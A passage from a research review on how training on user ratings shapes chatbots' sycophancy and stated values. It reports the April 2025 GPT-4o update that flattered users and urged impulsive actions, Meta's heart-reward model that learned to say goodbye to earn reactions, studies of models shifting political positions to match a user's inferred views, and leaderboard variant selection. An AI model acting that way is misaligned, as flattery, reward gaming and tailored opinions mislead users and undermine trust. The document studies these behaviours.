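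The largest changes came early, during supervised fine-tuning. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. The shift was almost complete after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed its probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. In both cases, the model picked up the slant of its training data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

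Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and report minimal drift. But one of the three algorithms, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27 with UltraFeedback, which is sizeable compared with the 0.38 from supervised fine-tuning. Most of the other changes were much smaller.

The researchers attribute the stability to the data. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the comparison carries little information about values. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. SimPO produced smaller shifts.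 PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that penalises drift from the starting model, produced almost no shift unless they loosened the penalty.

This probably explains some of the difference between the audits and the thumbs-up loop. The simulated users distinguished sharply between answers that agreed with them and answers that didn't, whereas the two answers in a typical public dataset pair differ little in this way. Ratings may therefore have little effect on stated values unless the candidate answers differ on something the raters care about. The models were small, though Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Engels and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning plays a similar role in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

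The experiment shows a change in stated values, but it was not designed to detect tailoring. The models got no description of the user, and averaging over a topic can hide a model that follows each question's slant. If a model supported immigration on questions that leaned in favor and opposed it on questions that leaned against, the shifts could cancel out, leaving only a visible fall in neutrality. After DPO on UltraFeedback, neutral answers on abortion fell by 0.13, while support rose by 0.07 and opposition by 0.06. This is consistent with following the slant, but a model that had simply become more willing to take sides could produce the same numbers. Scoring the questions that lean each way separately would distinguish the two explanations.

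## Products and leaderboard entries tuned to ratings

In the training experiments, researchers chose the raters and the reward. Companies also tune models on the reactions of real users, and three cases from 2025 are public in some detail: an update to ChatGPT, a model that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena, and a live test of heart reactions in Meta's own chatbot. The published measurements don't compare what each model told users with opposing views, so they are better evidence about the models' manner than about their stated values.

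### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By the start of May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. An update often combines many small training changes that the company has tested separately. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

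OpenAI reports that the updated model flattered people and, more seriously, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had each looked beneficial individually, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

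Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the difference 0.4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three.

OpenAI's review before launch didn't catch the update's sycophancy. The automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. The company had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. In the usual A/B test with a small number of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave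 more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later said was wrong.

Tailoring can look like an improvement in an A/B test of this kind. In the earlier thumbs-up example, a company that looked only at the average would choose the chatbot that matches each user's side over the neutral one.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night, it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

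OpenAI has seen users' stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that memory broadly increases it. Memory could still help a chatbot tailor its answers to the user, since stored notes can reveal a user's politics when the question doesn't.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an established part of how it teaches its models, so the April update probably changed how these ratings were used in training rather than introducing them.

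In the same statement, OpenAI proposed giving users more control, including a choice of several default personalities, because one default can't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. This would also tailor the chatbot to the user, but at the user's open request. OpenAI didn't specify whether the personalities would differ only in manner or also in the opinions they express.

Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI gives no weights for its reward signals and no results for a model trained without one of the changes. OpenAI's description suggests that the model adapted to each user, supporting whatever anger or doubts they expressed. Urging users to act on impulse also goes beyond tone. But OpenAI doesn't report whether the model took opposite sides on political questions for users who disagreed with each other.

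### A conversational variant of Llama 4

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025), advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of the model, which put that version in second place. Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, describes it as optimised for conversation and distinct from the released model.

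Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many people found the arena model drastically different from the one other services offered, even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the arena model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the arena model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons.

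LMArena's style adjustment lowered the variant from second place to fifth. The released model ranked 32nd on LMArena as of 12 April. The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models' scores often differed only marginally, so a fall of 30 places may sound larger than it was. Still, the style adjustment lowered the variant by only three places, which suggests that it had other advantages over the released model with these voters. These could include a chattier tone or better answers to the kind of prompt that arena visitors write. Meta's announcement doesn't explain how the company tuned the variant, so we can't tell which.

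LMArena had no rule specifically forbidding customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, addresses the problem most directly. If a model receives a public score before its official release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the public one, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ. Arena's rules still included this requirement in October 2026. LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 8 September, limits the leaderboard to generally available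 models but doesn't require this confirmation.

A developer that follows this rule can't advertise one model's score and release a different model, but it can still tune the model it releases to voters' preferences.

In the Llama case, Meta tuned a model's style to voters as a group, but there is no evidence that it tuned the model's values to each user. Every voter saw the same variant, and the differences observers reported were in length, formatting, emoticons and manner. A researcher might be able to run a stronger test on the published battles by finding voters who stated opposing opinions on the same subject and comparing the answers they received.

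### Choosing among private variants

A developer can also fit a model to the arena's voters without training on their votes, by entering many variants and releasing the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues looked for this practice in about 5,800 battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Meta's total rises to 43 with its entries on the separate image leaderboard. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena, and they disclose this.

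The highest of several measured scores tends to be too high, because luck often helps put a variant first. If the measured scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of ten will exceed the mean by about 1.54σ on average, and the best of twenty by about 1.87σ. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and report two results, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and a gain of about 50 points from twenty. Those gains would require a σ of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

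Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and found that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

The two sides partly measure different things. Arena's figure is roughly what luck alone would produce. A variant with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. New votes would correct that error. But if voters really prefer some variants to others, the winner keeps its advantage however many votes it receives.

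Singh and colleagues also tested the practice on the arena. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from the noise until more votes arrive. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. With that gap, voters should choose the higher-rated version about 55% of the time, though those intervals also overlap.

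In a statement that The Decoder quotes, LMArena's operators call it "a positive thing" if testing before release helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. This defence is reasonable if votes are a good guide to what a chatbot should say, but the audits give reason to doubt that they are, since arena voters leaned towards the more agreeable answer on contested moral claims and even on invalid ones. Picking the variant with the most votes works like best-of-N selection with a reward model, except that the candidates are whole models instead of single answers. If one variant agrees with its users more than the others do, and voters like that, the developer will tend to choose it even without aiming for agreement.

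Developers can also train on the arena data they collect. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. They trained models on mixtures containing different shares of arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show a gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that ArenaHard results correlate closely with the arena's. The experiment didn't test whether the models changed their answers to suit each user's opinions.

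Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, but it promised to mark scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

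The label that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 went further. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, regardless of how many variants the developer tested. This addresses scores that were high by luck. Arena didn't adopt the proposed limit on private variants, and in October 2026 its rules still let developers test as many as the system could handle.

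### Training on a predicted heart reaction

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model on reactions from users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were more closely associated with continued use of the chatbot. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of answers had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs up. These correlations don't show that earning more hearts would make users stay.

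Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, since the natural rate would have left very few. Each example included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and any heart came from the user who had asked the question, so the reward model could learn which answers please which kind of user.

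The reward model predicted real reactions well. The researchers used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. Across the versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when each version went live.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the rewards for helpfulness and safety the same and varying only the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, they assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

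| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | none | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28% gain therefore amounts to 280 more hearts per million answers. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 more hearts per million. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats prompts as independent, even though one person can write many of them.

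Both tuned versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said goodbye more often. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, even though the researchers had chosen the reward partly because it was associated with continued use.

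Rewarding hearts also conflicted with other aims. Safety scores fell in both tuned versions. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. It was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

This test isolates the effect of a user-feedback reward better than OpenAI's account does, because the three versions differed only in how much weight they gave that reward. Versions that gave hearts more weight received more hearts and lost more helpfulness. This supports OpenAI's explanation that adding a reward based on user feedback can weaken the influence of other rewards.

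The results provide less evidence about values. Han and colleagues conclude that the hearts reward mainly affected the model's personality. The number of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warmer tone might explain the gain by itself. But the comparisons covered tone, length, farewells, helpfulness and safety, so they could have missed a change in the opinions the model endorsed with different users. Such a change is plausible because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth alone made models agree more often with users' false beliefs.

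Han and colleagues suggest reducing the needless farewells by rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. This should work because a goodbye in the middle of a conversation is unhelpful. It would do less to reduce agreement with the user if the annotators whose judgments the helpfulness reward is based on also prefer answers that agree, as the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF did by a small margin.

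### Written rules and launch tests

OpenAI's written rules discouraged this behaviour before the April update. The Decoder reports that the February 2025 version of the Model Spec aimed for models to act like a "firm sounding board" and not simply hand out praise. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists rules from that version, including instructions to avoid sycophancy, not to lie, to assume an objective point of view, and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

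The last two rules need not conflict for the two residents with opposing ideas about the budget surplus. The chatbot could write the best case for a tax cut when the conservative asks for it, and the best case for public housing when the tenants' organiser does. If they ask which is better, it could give both the same account of the evidence, and it would not have to tell either resident that their own proposal is best.

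The April update shows that a written rule isn't enough to prevent sycophancy. OpenAI's testers knew the *Model Spec* well and were checking the model against its values, yet the company launched an update that broke the rule on sycophancy. In the 27 October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the document.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. Under this policy, the testers' unease in April could have stopped the update.

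When Meta released Llama 4, it published its own figures from tests of political even-handedness. Meta says the new models refuse fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. The share of unequal refusals, in which a model is more willing to answer one side than the other, was below 1%. The models gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, a rate Meta describes as comparable to that of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The announcement does not include the test questions or the rate of strongly leaning answers.

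Tests of this kind would miss tailoring to a user's politics if their prompts gave no hint of what those politics were. Standard benchmarks similarly missed the harmful behaviour of the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained.

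## How stated values change when the user changes

Researchers can detect whether a model tailors its answers to the user by asking it the same question repeatedly and changing only the information it is given about the user. Several groups have done this with written profiles, real chat histories, stored memories and stated political identities.

### A profile placed before the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 test messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement from a model. Each message fits one of 953 synthetic users and contains one claim, which the researchers labelled in advance as invalid, contested or unverifiable. They sent the messages to 14 models under 13 conditions and collected almost 600,000 answers.

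In six of the 13 conditions, the model first read a one-paragraph profile of a user who fit the message. In a seventh, it read a profile of someone as different as possible from that user in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. The other six had no profile. In ten of the 13 conditions, the model read a prewritten conversation of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of inappropriate agreement for every condition except the one with the mismatched profile.

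| Conversation before the question | Change without a profile | Further change with the matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | +7.0 |
| Maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| The same user's chats | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| A different user's chats | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| About half the user's chats, half maths and science | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| About a tenth the user's chats, the rest maths and science | +2.4 | +2.0 |

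With no profile or conversation, the models agreed inappropriately in about 21.6% of answers. The matching profile raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points. The mismatched profile raised it by only 0.35 points, which could be chance because the 95% confidence interval (−0.08 to 0.77) includes zero. The questions were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the content of the profile.

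The mismatched profile did not make the models more agreeable, so not just any personal description has that effect. A long input alone does not have it either, at least at this length, because the models agreed inappropriately slightly less often after reading the maths and science conversation.

The effect of the chats is harder to interpret, because a different user's chats raised inappropriate agreement slightly more than the same user's did. This part of the effect therefore doesn't depend on tailoring the answer to the user. Perhaps friendly conversation makes models more accommodating towards whoever they talk to next.

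The profile had less effect when a conversation separated it from the question. Its effect fell to 3.9 points after conversations about maths and science, and to 1.8 points after the user's own chats. The intervening text may have weakened the effect, and the user's chats may already have revealed much of what the profile contained.

All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often with the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A small increase doesn't always mean a model ignored the profile, because models with low starting rates often moved from mild disagreement to neutrality, which the yes-or-no measure doesn't count.

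The study also doesn't show why a matching profile has this effect. Suppose a user claims that his years of coaching prove that stretching prevents all injuries. A profile confirming that he is a coach might increase the model's tendency to please him, or it might make his claim seem more credible. The study provides little evidence about politics, because about 73% of the synthetic users had no political affiliation. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so they can't say whether it would reduce the effect.

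### Real chat histories

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges take their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these chat histories to several models and asked them new questions.

Their first measure, agreement sycophancy, covers advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counts as sycophantic if it doesn't suggest that the user did anything wrong. The table gives each model's sycophancy rate without history and the change, in percentage points, when the model read either the student's full history or a short memory profile made from it.

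| Model | Rate without history | Change with memory profile | Change with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | not significant | +25 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Machine-written conversations containing nothing about the student also raised agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini, so some of the increase for these models isn't tailoring to the user. The Llama results are also less certain because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' histories that made the model produce gibberish.

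The second measure, perspective sycophancy, is how far an answer mirrors the user's political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one policy the US government could adopt on subjects such as abortion, immigration and taxes. The students compared explanations written with and without their history and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their views. They also rated the model's guess at their politics.

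Adding the history made no significant difference on average. But the explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model had guessed those views accurately. Claude scored about 0.4 points higher when the student rated its guess very accurate than when it declined to guess, and GPT scored 0.24 points higher. One would expect this if mirroring depends on inferring the user's view. However, the researchers didn't assign accurate guesses at random, and students who revealed their politics may have differed in other ways. A model can also explain a policy without endorsing it, so some of the mirroring may be in which policy the model chose to explain.

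### Stored memories and moral dilemmas

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests value judgements more directly. It defines value-level sycophancy as taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the circumstances. It has 100 questions that test for this, many with exaggerated value claims that invite agreement. A language model scores the answers from 0 (complete sycophancy) to 100 (complete resistance).

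Without stored memories, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models scored between 83.4 and 94.0. Adding any of four memory systems lowered the scores to between 43.4 and 67.0. GPT-4o-mini's score fell most with the simplest system, which just retrieves passages that resemble the question, so the effect doesn't require a more elaborate memory.

The test has no counterpart to the mismatched profile. Without a run that uses someone else's memories, we can't tell whether the models were siding with this user or reacting to personal text in general. Other results suggest that distraction contributes. Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved entries even for unrelated questions. The models also gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. (Attention here is an internal weighting that roughly indicates which parts of the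 input a model draws on.)

### Records of real use

These experiments use questions designed to provoke agreement. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead catalogued the values Claude expressed in real use. The analysis covers 308,210 conversations on subjective matters, according to eWeek.

Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations, Anthropic reports. According to AI News, Claude reframed them in 6.6%, acknowledging them while offering another perspective, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Reframing was especially common in psychological and interpersonal advice. Claude typically resisted when users asked for unethical content or expressed harmful views.

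Strong support was more than nine times as common as strong resistance, but a model with fixed values could produce the same ratio if most users' values were ordinary. Claude also mirrors some of the values users express. For example, it is disproportionately likely to bring up authenticity when a user does. Anthropic says that such mirroring is sometimes appropriate and sometimes "pure sycophancy", and that the results don't distinguish between the two.

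The values Claude expressed most often were helpfulness (23.4%), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%) and clarity (16.6%). These figures pool all the conversations, so they don't show whether each value recurred with every kind of user. The four values mostly concern how Claude gives help, so even if they did recur, Claude could be equally professional and clear with both residents in the budget question while recommending the tax cut to one and housing to the other.

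### The same political question from different users

Chatbots' answers in real conversations are hard to compare because users ask different questions. To avoid this, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models identical survey questions and changed one introductory sentence. One version read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another, the user identified as a progressive Democrat.

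The main comparison uses the 500 questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans. When the user gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70–77% of questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be conservative and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be progressive. The conservative introduction moved the answers towards Republicans' about eight times as far as the progressive one moved them towards Democrats'. It also changed the answers much more than repeating a run did, so chance doesn't explain the result.

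One reason for the imbalance is that the answers already leaned left and had little room to move further left. The models may also have assumed that an unidentified user leaned left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time for an unidentified user, 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative.

The introductory sentence is ambiguous, because a model could treat it as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this doesn't fully explain the shift, partly because the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right. This is weak evidence, because if every model played the same conservative character, those that started further left would also have to move further right to match it. The models' predictions about the unidentified user are better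 evidence, because the prompt used to get them contained no partisan instruction.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, used biographies that varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Every model with enough usable answers shifted its answers towards the user's stated liberal or conservative identity. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than the other attributes, so the models responded much more to what the user said about politics than to demographic stereotypes.

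Users can also signal a side through their choice of words. In a separate test, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. The two terms also describe the subject differently, so the reversals aren't purely a response to the user.

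*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used the setup closest to an ordinary conversation. Scripted users revealed their views over seven messages, without naming a party, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored each position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted a balanced summary that stated no view as declining to take a position. The last column below gives the lowest and highest average scores across groups of users, using only answers that took a position.

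| System | Answers that took no position | Average position by user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases. Its answers to strongly conservative users were a mix of liberal, neutral and conservative positions that averaged near the middle. This is a change of stated value, and the result holds even if GPT-5.5's few missing answers are scored in the least favourable way. DeepSeek's average positions contradict each other more sharply, but they are based on the minority of answers in which it took a side.

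Claude's answers varied between users mainly in how often they took a position. It took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of those to everyone else. An audit that recorded only which positions Claude took would miss this difference. OpenAI and Anthropic both say publicly that they aim for political neutrality, but neither company's public rules specify how a model should treat users whose politics it has inferred.

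All six systems followed the user's preference on pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, since they are able to accommodate users. Five systems gave every user a firm answer on climate change and Nazism, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. Grok also adjusted its answers on gun control to users who had discussed only abortion, which suggests that it inferred their general ideology and applied it to a new subject.

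Before users revealed anything about themselves, most of the systems almost always declined to take a side on abortion. This is consistent with the idea that training on user ratings teaches chatbots to give answers users approve of. But a developer's rule against taking sides would have the same effect, and the systems could stop following that rule once a user has argued for one side over several messages.

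### Three explanations for the shift

Training on ratings could have taught models to use such cues about the user. The simulated therapy chatbot learned to treat gullible users differently because those users rewarded different answers, and a profile or a stated party affiliation gives a deployed model similar information. If models adjust their answers to win approval, a profile should affect those answers more when it describes someone who dislikes disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small difference in this direction, but they looked for it after the fact, and it could reflect differences between the questions written for different users.

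The second explanation is that the models are using relevant information about the user, just as a good adviser takes account of a person's job, health and goals. A user's party may be evidence about what the user is asking, though it is not evidence about whether abortion should be legal. If a user has spent seven messages setting out their principles, a model might take "should it be legal?" to mean "what follows from the principles I've described?" Its answer would then be advice about what those principles imply, even if it is worded like the model's own verdict.

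A model could also learn to shift its stated values by imitating its training text, before any human has rated an answer. People who introduce themselves as conservatives online probably often receive replies from other conservatives, so a model that predicts such exchanges accurately will express conservative opinions after a conservative introduction. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers could strengthen this tendency. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite earlier work in which instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, increased agreement on political questions when the model knew the user's ideology. Perez and colleagues found some evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback contributes too, so more than one stage of training may be involved.

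Studies that vary only the user don't separate these causes, because they test finished models. Comparing two releases of a product doesn't help much either. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. The two releases could differ in their original training text, fine-tuning examples, ratings and standing instructions, and any of these could explain the change.

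### The checkpoints to compare

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. To isolate the effect of ratings, a researcher would need at least four from the same model:

- one after it has learned to predict text;
- one after supervised fine-tuning;
- one after further training that includes user ratings;
- a twin of the third, trained from the same fine-tuned checkpoint for the same number of steps and with the same other rewards, but without user ratings.

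The researcher would give each checkpoint the same questions from liberal and conservative users and measure the gap between its average positions with the two groups. In an invented example on a ten-point scale, the gap is 0.5 after text prediction, 1.2 after fine-tuning, 2.4 after training with ratings, and 1.4 in the twin trained without ratings. Ratings account for 1.0 point of the final gap. Of the other 1.4 points, 1.2 were there before the last stage and 0.2 came from the other rewards.

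The questions should include some whose answers should depend on the user's circumstances and some whose answers shouldn't. If a model is only making ordinary use of information, the gap should appear on the first kind and be close to zero on the second. The researcher should count refusals separately, because later training may teach a model to decline political questions, which would hide a gap that is still there. The first checkpoint won't reliably behave like a chatbot, so all four checkpoints should receive the question as the same written dialogue to continue.

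Researchers have already built parts of this experiment. Bhatia and colleagues asked their questions throughout training, and adding liberal, conservative and mismatched profiles to those questions would show at which stage the gap appears. For the deployed systems in Timoneda's study, probably only the developers have the checkpoints and the rating data needed to train the twin.

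## Tests of whether models choose by one ordering

In most studies that vary the user, researchers record the model's opinions. Other researchers have models repeatedly choose between two options, then check whether a single ranking could have produced the choices.

### Fitting a utility to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 chat models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times in each order. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to pick the most informative ones, where the outcomes seemed closely matched and had appeared in few comparisons.

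They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It represents the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1 and a pet parrot has 0. If both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak 84% of the time. If both are 2, the figure is 69%.

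The fit ranks options by their mean value to the model and treats the remaining variation as noise. If a model chooses a kayak over a parrot in seven answers out of ten, the fit attributes the other three to momentary variation in how much the model values each. But a model that 30% of the time presented a persona who loves parrots would produce the same split.

The fit also averages out the effects of presentation order. On pairs where GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50%, as it should for a tie, but a model that responded only to position would produce the same average. One way to tell the two apart is to improve one outcome slightly. An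 indifferent model should then choose that outcome in both orders, while a model that responds only to position should keep giving the same letter.

More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, made more coherent choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models.

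These choices are hypothetical, and Mazeika and colleagues class them as stated preferences. To test whether the fitted utilities also matched the models' answers to open-ended questions, they asked questions such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The utilities may also differ from what a model says about its values. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that it may deny any such preference if asked directly. The ratio comes from fitting a curve, a·ln(N) + b, to the utility of N lives in each country, so it depends on that curve as well as on the choices.

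These results count against the reading that the largest models have no stable ordering. They don't distinguish between the other three readings, because the questions included no information about the user. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same when the researchers changed the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, or put the question after a long software log. None of these changes indicated that the user was a conservative or a tenants' organiser. A model with a separate ranking for each resident could pass all these checks by using its default ranking throughout.

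### A test for more than one noisy ordering

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around one ranking is enough to explain models' inconsistent choices. They gave seven open-weight models every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists. The lists of jokes and of people a self-driving car might sacrifice called for judgement. The lists of American cities, compared by population, and of isotopes, compared by half-life, had correct answers. The researchers used four wordings of each prompt, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters.

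One test relies on a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Suppose it chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. It should then choose A over C at least 80% of the time, so a rate of 70% falls short by 10 percentage points.

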